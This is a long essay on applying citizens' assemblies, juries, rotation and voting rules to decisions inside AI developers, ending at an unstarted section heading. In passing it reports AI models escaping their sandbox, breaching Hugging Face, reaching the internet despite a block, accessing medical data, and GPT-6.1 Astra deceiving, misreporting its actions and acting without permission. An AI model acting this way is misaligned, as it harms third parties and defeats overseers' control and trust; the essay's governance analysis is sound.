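# Democratic constraints on decisions inside AI developers and their oversight bodies

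## Who decides inside an AI developer, and what democratic devices would change

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are companies that build AI models at or near the most capable level currently available. In each company, a few executives, directors and staff decide whether to train a model, who can use it and when to hold it back. Their choices affect people who never agreed to be affected. In the summer of 2026, two OpenAI models under test broke out of their isolated environment and breached another company, Hugging Face, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

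Democracies and older republics have long experience of restraining small groups that hold large powers. Four of their devices could in principle work inside an AI developer, or inside a body that several developers or states share: citizens' assemblies, rotation of office, randomly selected juries and collective decision rules. How much each device would restrain the people in charge depends on which decision it applies to and who makes that decision today.

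### The decisions at issue

The earliest decision is whether to start a training run, the long computation in which a model acquires its abilities, and whether to stop one that has begun. On 20 September 2026, a research model in training at OpenAI got around a block on internet access and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring software raised an alarm after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. Each company decides for itself whether to pause, and companies do not always agree. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* described OpenAI pausing some work for safety reasons only days after Anthropic had insisted it had no need to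 slow down.

Developers also set the risk thresholds that trigger such pauses. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on the gravest dangers, covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each has a "High" level, at which OpenAI requires safeguards before release, and a "Critical" level, at which it also requires them during development. The framework aims to prevent the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, sets a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. How much harm is too much is a value judgement that no laboratory test can settle, and OpenAI made that judgement by itself in the Preparedness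 Framework.

Someone must then decide whether a particular model has crossed the line. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, said the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, then an upcoming model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. Eleven days later, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework itself. The 2025 text had promised an update before any model reached the Critical level, so a rewrite was expected, but OpenAI was still working on it after saying it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level. The same text allows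 OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without them, provided that OpenAI admits the change publicly, does not meaningfully raise the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival.

A company can sell a model to everyone, restrict access to it or shelve it. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos only to approved organisations, according to ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*.

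Less visibly, developers write the documents that state a model's values, such as what it should refuse and whose instructions take priority when two people want different things. In 2025 OpenAI removed the risk of AI persuasion from its Preparedness Framework and left it to its values document, the Model Spec, along with its rules for users and other measures. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) places the choice of a model's values among the questions whose answers will probably differ with culture and context, and technical skill gives nobody a special claim to answer those questions.

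The last decision is whether to disclose an incident. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI's own teams investigate, and the company then determines whether reporting is legally required or otherwise advisable. The delay can be long. Jackson (2026) complains in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that OpenAI apparently left officials uninformed for weeks after its agents had accessed Australian government medical data.

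### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra shows how such a decision looks from outside. The company had planned to release the model, a successor to GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, in October 2026. The new model was meant to carry out complex tasks in ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex with less human help. OpenAI dropped the release on 28 September.

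The evidence came from OpenAI's own tests. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, a Reuters dispatch, says that researchers raised concerns during testing and that the model fell short on alignment, meaning how far a system follows human intent. It deceived more than its predecessor and at times misreported its own actions. It also continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, though The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that the original report did not identify them. The new model was also less likely to give up when a task became difficult, and Jain described a trade-off between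 that persistence and staying within bounds.

OpenAI weighed the model's greater diligence against its weaker obedience and chose caution. Jain explained the decision, but the press reports do not name the person who made it or mention a vote or any role for the board. Those without a say included the customers who expected the model, the organisations that a misbehaving agent might break into, and governments, which had no power to make the decision in OpenAI's place.

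Jackson thinks OpenAI probably reached the right answer but should not have been the one to decide. He argues that a company has strong financial reasons to keep the best model on the market and that a rival can profit from any delay, so good conduct in September does not guarantee good conduct with the next model. By contrast, David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former Trump administration adviser on AI, thinks AI companies should manage any safety risks themselves, according to CBS News.

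The decision also covered only public release. ITPro notes that OpenAI did not say whether it would keep testing the model internally. The rogue-agent incidents of the preceding months had come largely from internal evaluations rather than from customers. Jackson adds that the company will build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model. A panel with power only over releases would have had no say in the internal testing or the reuse of the base model.

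### How authority runs through the company

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect a board of directors, the board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, and the chief executive runs the business through staff, including those who work on safety. Shareholders rarely make decisions about particular products. Some frontier developers have changed the top of this structure. A nonprofit foundation oversees OpenAI's business, and a trust helps choose Anthropic's directors. Below the board, these developers are organized like ordinary companies.

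OpenAI has published the lower half of its decision chain in some detail. Under its April 2025 framework, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews the test results for each covered model, judges whether the safeguards suffice and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee then makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. The framework states that leadership can decide without the group, which has no ability to "filibuster". These general rules show who had formal authority, but they do not establish who decided the Astra case, which concerned deception and obedience more than the three capabilities that the framework tracks.

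The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above the chief executive. OpenAI announced in 2024 that this would become an independent oversight committee, chaired by the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, and that management would brief it on safety evaluations before major releases. Quartz reported that the committee, together with the full board, can delay a release until it is satisfied. The 2025 framework also lets the board reverse a decision or order a different course. But a board's powers can be hard to use. OpenAI's directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, and he was back within days.

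Ordinary employees do not vote, but they can ask for a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation, and they can report suspected breaches.

### What "democratic" means here

AI companies often say that they are democratising AI, but they usually don't mean sharing control over decisions. Seger and colleagues separate four meanings of the term. Democratising use means letting more people use AI, as when Microsoft promised to make it "accessible to all". Democratising development means helping more people to build AI, and their example is BLOOM, a language model that more than 1,000 volunteers developed over a year. Democratising profits means spreading the money AI makes, for instance through taxes that pay for a basic income. Democratising governance means spreading influence over whether, how and by whom AI is built, used and shared.

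These aims can conflict. If the public wants a dangerous model kept under restriction, a company that publishes it for anyone to modify lets more people take part in development but overrides the public's wishes. Seger and colleagues conclude that governance takes precedence, because wider access is good only if the people it affects would want it. By that reasoning, whether the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra was democratic depends on who took part in the decision, not on the millions of users who went without the product. The devices below all belong to governance in this sense. Their aim is legitimacy, which Seger and colleagues describe as acceptance that the process was fair and well considered, even among people who dislike the result.

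### Four devices and what each constrains

Two of the devices use sortition, which means choosing decision-makers by lottery from a defined population. Organisers usually stratify the lottery so that the group matches the population on traits such as age, sex and region. If they issue an open invitation instead, the people who accept differ from those who decline, often in how strongly they feel about the subject. A lottery reduces this self-selection but does not eliminate it, because people can also decline a lottery invitation, and stratification corrects only for the traits that organisers measure.

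In a citizens' assembly, roughly 50 to 200 people chosen by stratified lottery hear evidence, deliberate, and make recommendations or decisions. An assembly suits broad questions, and it changes who sets the aims. It could decide how much risk of mass harm is acceptable in exchange for faster medical research, or what a model should do when a user's wishes conflict with a bystander's interests. It would be poorly suited to judging one model's test results at short notice.

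That is closer to a citizen jury, a smaller randomly selected panel that gives a verdict on one defined question. In the Astra case, the question might have been whether the model met the release standard the company had already published. A jury changes who gives the verdict but not the standard, so an honest jury applying a lax standard would pass a dangerous model that met it.

Rotation of office means short or non-renewable terms, which limit how long anyone can hold power, however they got it. One reason to want it is to guard against capture, in which the people an overseer is supposed to oversee come to control it through appointments, money, information or the agenda. Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group already serve one-year terms, and the company expects the chair to change. But leadership appoints the members, can reappoint them and picks the chair, so a member who wants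 another year has to please the people whose plans the group reviews. Rotation of this kind brings in new perspectives but does little to protect the group's independence.

A decision rule determines how members' votes become a group decision, including how many members must agree. If a board of nine votes on releasing a model under a simple majority, five votes are enough to release it. Under a two-thirds supermajority (a supermajority is any required share above one half), release needs six votes, so four members can block it. Under unanimity, every member has a veto, the power to block a decision alone. If the model is instead released unless two-thirds vote to shelve it, four members can force the release. What happens when the board cannot agree therefore matters as much as the required share of votes. The Safety Advisory Group avoids this problem by leaving any final decision to its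 chair, which is quick but gives the other members no formal power.

The same devices could work in a shared oversight body, an organisation that sets or checks rules for several developers or states, such as the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reports that on 30 November 2026 OpenAI called on leading developers to prove that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each new capability threshold, so that cautious firms would not lose out commercially. Someone would have to judge that proof, and if the judge were a body with members, it would need terms of office and a voting rule.

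### From advice to binding decision

A panel's composition does not indicate how much power it has. An assembly of 200 citizens can have less influence than one director. Four grades of power recur, and OpenAI's published rules contain something close to each.

| Power of the panel | What the company must do | Nearest counterpart at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Nothing; it may ignore the panel | The Safety Advisory Group's recommendations |
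| Duty to respond | Answer publicly, with reasons, by a set date | A promise to publish its reasoning on major releases |
| Veto | Abandon or hold the plan that the panel rejects | The board's power to reverse a decision |
| Binding decision | Carry out what the panel decides, because law or contract requires it | The board's power to order a revised course |

The counterparts in the table are only loose matches. For example, OpenAI's promise to explain major releases commits it to giving reasons but not to answering objections. All the counterparts are also inside the company or on its board.

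A duty to respond is useful because a company that must explain its decisions publicly needs reasons for them, but the company can still reject what it is asked to do. A veto is stronger, but it can only block an action. A jury with a veto over releases would have had nothing to block in September 2026, when OpenAI had already chosen to hold the model back, but it could have stopped the release if the executives had wanted to go ahead. A binding decision can block or require an action, so it could also make a reluctant company publish an incident report or stop a training run.

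Even a panel with binding power can decide only the question in its remit, within the limits the remit sets on its authority. Whoever writes the remit can leave out awkward questions. The source of the panel's power also matters. OpenAI's leadership decides on changes to the Preparedness Framework after hearing from the Safety Advisory Group, and the board can reverse those decisions. If a citizen panel's veto came from a similar document, the executives it had blocked could propose removing the veto.

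## Proposals for citizen power over AI developers, and the reasons for and against

OpenAI's published rules give every binding power to executives and directors. Five proposals would give ordinary citizens some power, though not always binding, over developers like OpenAI. The earliest, a 2023 paper on democratising AI by Seger and colleagues, suggested that a body chosen by lottery could elect an oversight board from a list of nominees. In June 2026, Frazier's *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposed a randomly selected council to choose the values documents for models that the US government buys. In August, *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, by the Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore, called for a worldwide consultation in three tiers. A month later, Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, argued in *Let The People Set The Pace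 Of Frontier AI* for a citizens' assembly on how fast the technology should advance. The most sweeping plan is *How to Make AI Serve the Public*, by One Project, a group that the software entrepreneur Justin Rosenstein co-founded. It proposes a permanent international institution, the Global AI Assembly (GAIA).

| Proposal | Who sits | How they get there | What they decide | What makes it stick | Largest open question |
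|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landemore and Tang | A citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity | Lottery | The pace of frontier AI | Rivals can see each other holding back | Whether Washington and Beijing would trust it |
| Landemore | Chatbot users, then online groups, then citizens' assemblies | Open participation, later lottery | A global constitution for AI | Reputation, and exclusion from research and chip deals | Who keeps the companies' tools honest |
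| Frazier | 100 people from across the United States | Lottery, for two-year terms | Which three model constitutions qualify | Access to federal contracts | Who certifies that a model follows its constitution |
| One Project | Assemblies from city to global level, with an expert standards body | Lottery for the assemblies | Goals and red lines for AI | Chip controls, regulation, public shareholdings, lawsuits | How states would agree to create it |
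| Seger and colleagues | An oversight board | A lottery-chosen body elects it from nominees | Whatever the board's remit covers | The board's founding document | Who draws up the list |

### Relying on trust and reputation

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for companies to slow the pace at which AI models improve, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours. Landemore and Tang doubt that agreement between chief executives can slow anything by itself. The companies are racing each other, and so are the United States and China. Each race helps sustain the other, because "If we slow down, China wins" is the main argument that American companies and officials use against binding rules.

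The essay treats both races as stag hunts, after Jean-Jacques Rousseau's parable of hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, but then the stag escapes and the others go hungry. Every hunter would rather have a share of the stag, so a hunter leaves only if he doubts that the others will stay. In the AI version, the stag is a slowdown long enough to make frontier models safe, and the hare is the lead that one company or country gets by racing on.

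A made-up example shows how fragile this cooperation is. Suppose a share of the stag is worth 4 to a hunter and a hare is worth 3, but staying is worth nothing if anyone else leaves. If the hunter thinks there is a probability *p* that everyone else will stay, he expects 4*p* from staying and 3 from leaving, so he should stay only if *p* is above 75%. With five other hunters, all equally reliable and acting independently, each must be more than 94% likely to stay. Small doubts about each rival are therefore enough to start a race that nobody wants. More encouragingly, the argument implies that good information can prevent the race without a world government to punish deserters.

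But the conclusion depends on what a hunter gets by leaving while the others stay. If that payoff is 5, more than a share of the stag, then leaving is the better choice whatever the others do. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and better information does not help, because each hunter would leave even if certain that the others would stay. For AI, the payoff represents how much a developer or government values a lead after allowing for the chance that racing ends in disaster for everyone. Landemore and Tang think a shared slowdown is worth more than a lead, but anyone who considers the danger small will probably disagree.

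The reactions to Amodei's essay suggest that not everyone sees a slowdown as a stag hunt, in which all sides gain most by cooperating but each must trust the others to do so. Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026) recounts that Amodei would limit any slowdown to the size of America's lead over China, since going further would let Chinese projects pull ahead. That position fits a player who wants to cooperate but does not trust the others. President Trump, by contrast, dismissed the warnings as exaggerated, and China's foreign ministry complained of fearmongering and "vicious competition". A government that does not believe in the danger has no reason to join a slowdown, even with proof that its rivals are keeping their word.

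Landemore and Tang say that players who do want to slow down need assurance, which takes verification and a witness all sides believe. Anthropic and OpenAI have begun on verification by both promising independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. But the companies engage those evaluators and define the risk thresholds they apply, which will not reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. A citizens' assembly independent of developers and national governments is meant to supply the missing credibility. Choosing its members by lottery helps because no company or state can pick them.

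The assembly's members could not look inside a data centre to see whether a training run is under way, so they would still rely on the same evaluators, who would need access to Chinese developers as well as American ones. A government could also put pressure on members who live under its rule. The assembly seems better suited to judging how much slowing is enough, which is partly a matter of values, than to certifying that everyone has slowed.

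In her August plan, Landemore proposes beginning with the chatbots that people already use, because time may be short. OpenAI reported more than a billion monthly ChatGPT users in June 2026, and Google and Meta report audiences of similar size. If she had a few years, she would hold in-person deliberations in as many countries as possible, ending in a global citizens' assembly. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) had already made a case for that approach.

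In the first tier, these chatbots would ask people what they want AI to do for them, what it must never be allowed to do and who should govern it. AI models would combine the answers into a draft constitution within months, with separate results for each region so that disagreements stay visible. In the second tier, people would discuss the draft with each other online, with AI systems facilitating, and could replace parts of it. The third tier would consist of local and national citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible, and a final global assembly that could ratify, amend or supersede the earlier work. If time ran out before the later tiers finished, the first draft would still be available.

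Landemore acknowledges three weaknesses in that draft. Chatbot users are not a representative sample of humanity. The models that summarise their answers have biases, and she cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 models with survey respondents in 88 countries and found that the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average person's. Outsiders also could not easily check how millions of answers became one text. She suggests having several models debate the draft to create a record of their disagreements, but admits that a few companies would still control all of the models.

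That last weakness is the most serious here, since the aim is to constrain those companies. The companies would ask the questions, run the summarising software and hold the raw answers, which is a form of capture through control of information and the agenda. The slower tiers are supposed to correct this, and Landemore wants the United Nations to convene the last one so that the companies do not end up owning the process. Some groundwork exists. *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) described a permanent global assembly then being set up, with climate as its first subject, and a campaign called Citizens' Track on AI is pressing for citizen deliberation within international AI governance.

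No court could enforce the finished constitution. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments break daily but which gained influence over decades as campaigners cited it. She also expects states and companies that refuse to take part to lose access to joint safety research and favourable chip deals. Those penalties would be much stronger than embarrassment, but they depend on governments or companies choosing to impose them. Building influence over decades may also be too slow, because the argument for the constitution begins with the fear that there may not be even a few years to act.

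### Relying on contracts, law and company rules

Frazier's plan is smaller and uses federal contracts to put pressure on developers. To qualify for a contract, a model would have to follow one of three constitutions (Anthropic's term for its own values document) chosen by a council of 100 citizens. A developer could refuse and lose the government's business, but Frazier expects few to do so. He also thinks large firms and nonprofits would come to prefer models that meet the same standard.

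Council members would spend three months learning about AI before their two-year terms began. They would choose among constitutions submitted by developers, nonprofit and university research groups, and members of the public who gathered at least 100,000 electronic signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, would analyse the submissions, study how models trained on each one performed, and recall the council if new capabilities made a chosen constitution inadequate. Each new council could keep, amend or replace its predecessor's choices.

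The design avoids having a committee write a 50-page document, and CAISI's analysis should expose texts with dangerous gaps. But the council's members would change every two years while CAISI's staff stayed, and experts from government and industry would write the training materials. A council that learns about AI from the people it is judging may come to see the options as they do. If the three winning documents were the ones the largest developers already used, the council would have changed very little.

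A model may also disobey a good constitution. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it deceived more than its predecessor and went ahead without permission. Those are failures to follow instructions rather than defects in a published text. Frazier's council would have had no say in the decision to shelve the model or in whether to train it. He calls his proposal a sketch and says its details may contain fatal flaws.

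One Project wants a single set of binding rules for every company. It argues that chief executives rightly fear being overtaken if they slow down, so no company can solve the problem alone. GAIA's citizens' assemblies would decide what AI should serve and which risks are unacceptable. An expert body, answerable to the assemblies, would turn those decisions into technical standards. Towns would decide local matters, such as whether to accept a data centre, while safety standards would apply everywhere. The public would also receive a share of AI's profits and hold governing stakes in the largest companies.

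Existing governments would do most of the enforcing. They could withhold the advanced chips that frontier training requires, apply laws such as the European Union's AI Act, and attach conditions to subsidies. One Project thinks this could work without China if the democratic states that control the chip supply acted together. GAIA would use these measures to deter developers from racing, whereas Landemore and Tang's proposal would make slowing down safe for developers that already want to. GAIA's approach is better if the race is a prisoner's dilemma, because each developer would then have reason to keep racing even if the others slowed down.

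The global assembly is also far harder to create. One Project's model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which it says did not need the Soviet Union's agreement on every point. But the Soviet Union was a founding member, so the precedent gives little support to leaving out the other superpower. One Project does not specify the assembly's size, how seats would be divided between countries, or how states would hand over authority. It expects public shareholdings to come about most probably through a crisis, when a company needs rescuing and the state can demand shares in return.

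The suggestion by Seger and colleagues needs no treaty. Randomly chosen citizens would elect overseers to do the continuing work. This board could include people who understand AI, and they could stay long enough to learn how the company operates. However, much of the citizens' power would pass to whoever nominates the candidates. If the company does, every possible winner will be acceptable to it. Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas devised a more direct variant, published by Democracy Without Borders, that would add a citizens' assembly to OpenAI's appointed board or replace the board with one.

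### The claim of the people affected

Altman recently said that "the world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology" when explaining how OpenAI's attitude to strict guardrails differs from Anthropic's. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, replies that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. This is the most common argument for citizen power, that people who bear a risk should have a say in whether to accept it.

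Stated that broadly, the principle would give competitors' shareholders a vote on whether OpenAI releases a better model, because the release would lose them money. Few people would accept that. The argument is much stronger when a company exposes people to serious physical or financial harm that they have not agreed to and cannot avoid. Hugging Face, for example, did not agree to be a target in OpenAI's tests, and it could not have avoided becoming one by declining to use ChatGPT.

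Even then, the principle does not by itself require a lottery. Drivers expose pedestrians to danger every day, and societies deal with that through laws and elected legislatures. But a lottery can represent a very large population with a group small enough for its members to talk to each other. *Reimagining Democracy for AI* recommends it for that reason, since everyone has a roughly equal chance of selection. DemocracyNext's *AI governance* similarly argues that AI affects everybody but nobody can take part in every decision, so random selection lets people take turns being responsible.

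The argument also gives Australians the same kind of claim to be in the draw as Americans, because OpenAI's agents reached Australian medical data. Frazier's council would leave Australians out. That may be defensible for a body that advises the US government on its own purchases, but he also hopes its standards will spread through the private market, where the models have users worldwide.

### Companies that act like governments

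*In Defense of Workplace Democracy* (2016), by Landemore and the sociologist Isabelle Ferreras, makes a different argument by comparing the firm with the state. Both make rules that the people under them have to obey. If that is why citizens should control their government, then employees should have a share in controlling their company, unless some difference between the two matters enough to block the conclusion. The paper considers the differences usually proposed, including that shareholders own the firm, that employees agreed to work there and that they can leave. None of these is obviously decisive. For example, people can also leave their country, but few would say that this cancels their right to vote.

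Frontier developers resemble governments more than most companies do. Their values documents determine what hundreds of millions of people can get help with, and when Anthropic limited Claude Mythos to approved organisations, it decided who could have a capability that affects national security. In September 2026, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told the General Assembly that power was moving from governments to a handful of corporations and individuals (Hendrix 2026, *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI*).

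AI developers resemble governments only in part. OpenAI cannot tax or imprison anyone, and a dissatisfied customer can quickly switch to Gemini. Governments can also still overpower developers. One Project recounts that the US Department of War labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to remove safeguards, yet accepted nearly identical terms from a competitor. This suggests that developers are still subject to state power, even if the state governs them badly.

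The firm-state analogy also supports giving power to a different group than most of the proposals do. Employees have the first claim to a vote because they live under the company's authority every working day. The argument can be stretched to cover users, who have to accept the model's rules, but not a hospital patient whose records an AI agent steals. The company never governed that patient, and her claim comes from the risk it imposed on her. An institution based on the analogy alone would look more like a works council than like GAIA.

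### Keeping power in many hands

People who have tried to seize control of a country have always needed helpers, such as soldiers and officials, who could refuse to take part. Advanced AI could remove that protection by doing the helpers' work, so whoever controlled the systems would need far fewer people to cooperate. Inside a developer, a chief executive might secretly give himself access to a model without safeguards, or a few engineers might train a hidden loyalty into it. A similar group could form inside a government.

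Dispersed authority is a defence if several independent people must agree before anyone can take such a step. Members chosen by lottery have an advantage in this role, because a plotter cannot spend years placing allies in seats filled by random draw. One Project adds that members chosen this way have no donors to please. Vergne, in *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, fears that wealth, knowledge and political influence will collect inside a few closed systems, and recommends citizens' assemblies that use AI but keep authority over it.

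This argument requires more of an institution than the previous two. An assembly that meets once and publishes principles would not notice a secret loyalty, let alone prevent one. To help against a plot, a citizen body would need a standing veto over changes to a model's values and over privileged access, and technical inspectors who report to it rather than to the chief executive. Of the five proposals, only GAIA includes an expert body answerable to citizens, but One Project intended that body to write standards.

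Some designs would do little against certain groups trying to seize power, or could even help them. Frazier's council depends on federal procurement, so it offers weak protection if the group is in the White House. GAIA would set rules, distribute money and hold shares in the companies, so anyone who gained control of its permanent staff would have a great deal of power in one place. One Project's local and national assemblies would offer some protection if they could refuse orders from above.

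### Elected governments already have this job

Legislatures can already regulate AI companies, and voters can remove legislators who do it badly, but they cannot vote out 100 people chosen at random. On this view, citizens who dislike OpenAI's choices should elect representatives who will restrain it, and a second institution would only make it less clear who is responsible.

The usual reply is that the elected bodies are not doing the job. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin cites polls in which four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if that slows development, and 67% think AI is advancing too quickly, against 2% who think it is advancing too slowly. In the November 2026 elections, the Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate. But a strong AI law would need 60 Senate votes to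 get past a filibuster, and the president opposes binding rules. Overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, so even if every Democrat voted for the law, it would need the votes of 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 40 in the House.

This is good evidence of a gap between public opinion and law, but weaker evidence for assemblies, because the same election shows that ordinary politics is starting to respond. Wiblin thinks AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important cause of the swing, and he sees possible majorities in both parties for protecting whistleblowers and requiring incident reports to Congress. The more durable argument for assemblies is that elections bundle issues together. A voter who cares about AI and ten other things has one vote to cover them all, whereas an assembly can spend weeks on a single question.

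Frazier adds that a large share of Americans would reject any values Congress chose for AI, just because Congress had chosen them. He may be right, but a council's choices could meet the same reaction once one party disliked them. Random selection makes it hard to accuse the members of partisanship, but it doesn't give losers another chance at the next election, and that prospect is much of why they accept defeat in ordinary politics.

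A larger difficulty is that most of the enforcement in these plans depends on elected officials. Procurement rules, chip controls and regulation all need a government to act, so an assembly created because Congress is paralysed will still need Congress or the president to enforce its decisions. The exceptions are company rules, which executives can propose to change, and reputational pressure, which a determined company can ignore. Assemblies therefore make more sense as a supplement to elected government. A legislature could give an assembly a question that legislators find too awkward to settle, and bind itself to reply. Landemore seems to accept such a division. She argued in a 2026 interview for *Scaling Laws*, a podcast on AI and law, that officials, experts and companies should not decide *alone*.

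The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy pays too much attention to random selection and deliberation, and should instead study enduring publics and how they shape collective behaviour. This matters for proposals to govern AI developers because a citizens' assembly disbands after it reports, while a union or political party is still there a year later to complain if the company did nothing. Without such allies, a citizen body would have trouble enforcing even a duty to respond.

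### Safety questions need experts

People without technical training cannot tell from test results whether a model could break into a power grid, so most of the proposals divide the work between citizens and specialists. One Project would have citizens decide which risks are unacceptable and leave the methods to specialists. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* divides the work more carefully. It says assemblies should settle values and the acceptable level of risk, set limits in advance for officials who must act in an emergency, and judge afterwards whether institutions behaved legitimately, but should not diagnose technical incidents.

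On 20 September, a model in an OpenAI training run reached the internet, and OpenAI stopped the run hours later. A citizens' assembly could not have met in that time, but it could have decided months earlier that a run must stop within half an hour of a security alarm unless a named manager gives written reasons for continuing. Engineers would then work out how the model reached the internet, and a citizen jury could later ask whether OpenAI had followed the rule and, if not, whether its reasons were good enough.

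Values and facts are harder to separate than this example suggests. Suppose an assembly rules that a release must carry less than a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing a thousand people. One expert puts the chance at 1 in 1,000, which is ten times the limit, and another puts it at 1 in 100,000, which is a tenth of it. The choice of expert then decides whether the model can be released, even though the assembly set the limit. If the company makes that choice, the assembly has very little power over the decision.

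Citizens can recover some control by deciding beforehand what happens when experts disagree. They might require the company to delay a release if any credible estimate is above the limit, until it has answered that estimate. Whether the company should wait or the public should bear the risk is a value question, and knowing how neural networks work does not settle it. Which dangers to test for is also partly a value question. When OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, it was judging which harms belong in its strictest category, and it could reasonably have asked a lay panel for its view.

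An encouraging precedent comes from biology. Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026) describes how Cambridge, Massachusetts, responded in 1976 to Harvard's plan for a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different species. The mayor feared a plague, and leading scientists argued in public on both sides. The city appointed a review board of residents, including a nurse, a nun, an engineer and a former mayor. After months of hearings, the board let the research go ahead under safeguards similar to those scientists had recommended the year before at a conference in Asilomar, California.

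The board's members were laypeople who understood enough to reach a sensible verdict. Residents who had feared a plague had more reason to trust the rules once their neighbours had examined them. That is one reply to a sceptic who might say the review was unnecessary if the board ended up agreeing with the scientists. Observer also credits the rules with making Cambridge a centre of biotechnology, but their effect is hard to separate from that of having Harvard and MIT in the city. The comparison with AI is imperfect. The city picked the board's members without a lottery, and they could hear rival scientists argue over largely public research, whereas the company that wants to release an AI model holds much of the evidence about it before release.

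### The public may choose badly

Austin cites a poll in which 63% of Americans favoured a pause in AI development and data-centre construction so that safeguards could be put in place. Anyone who expects AI to speed up cures for major diseases could regard a long pause as a terrible mistake that would harm patients. Citizens might also make the opposite mistake and approve a dangerous model because they enjoy using the current one, or they might look after their own country and neglect everyone else.

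A fair test compares citizens with the people who decide now. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, has said he would much rather have the current companies define reasonable boundaries. The essay from Democracy Without Borders responds that those companies have a conflict of interest between profit and humanity's welfare. An executive who fully understands the danger may still take the risk if a rival is about to launch. People drawn by lot mostly lack that commercial motive, though they have less to lose if their mistake ruins the company.

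Opinion polls also cannot reliably predict what an assembly would decide, because they record what people think before they have had the chance an assembly gives them to look into the subject. Whether that chance improves their judgement needs to be tested by experiment.

In the meantime, designers can limit the damage that a bad decision would do. A panel with only a veto can delay a useful model but cannot force a company to release a harmful one. That makes sense if a mistaken release is much harder to undo than a mistaken delay. This is plausible for a model that can help build biological weapons, but much less so for a slightly better translation tool. A veto could also lapse after six months unless a new panel renewed it. Frazier would limit error by having citizens choose from options that CAISI has already examined. Each of these limits gives some power to whoever sets it, so a panel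 with enough of them will decide nothing important.

### Owners and staff have rights too

Investors paid for the computers and risked their money, so giving control of the company to strangers appears to take away something that belongs to them. But a safety rule, such as a public veto over releases that threaten mass harm, takes nothing they were entitled to. Owning a model does not include a right to endanger people who had no part in it, just as owning a factory does not include a right to poison the river.

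The same answer does not apply to everything in the proposals. One Project also wants the public to hold governing shares and direct companies towards public goals, arguing that models learned from centuries of humanity's writing, science and conversation. That may justify a tax or a payment, but it is harder to argue that contributing to the training data gives people a right to run the company. Shares given in exchange for a bailout are easier to defend, because the owners would get something in return. Frazier's plan interferes least with ownership, because any developer can turn down the contracts.

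Employees have a different complaint, that an assembly of 100 strangers would get power over the company while they got none. That would be odd, since employees are already under the company's authority and know more than any assembly about what goes on there. Many are also worried. Landemore and Tang note that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have called on Washington to support an international slowdown. According to Eunews, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, told reporters that some colleagues shared his fears but had come to accept the race as a given.

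Yet employees cannot simply stand in for the public, because their salaries, and often the value of their shares, depend on the success of the next model. DemocracyNext argues that owners, workers, experts or politicians alone cannot answer questions that are really for society. One sensible division would give staff a vote on how the company treats them, through board seats or otherwise, and let citizens decide on risks to outsiders. The two groups would also need each other. A citizen panel that hears only from management will learn only what management wants it to know, and an engineer with bad news needs to be able to tell someone who has the power to act on it and no stake in the launch.

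## Lot, rotation and juries in Athens, Rome, Venice and Florence

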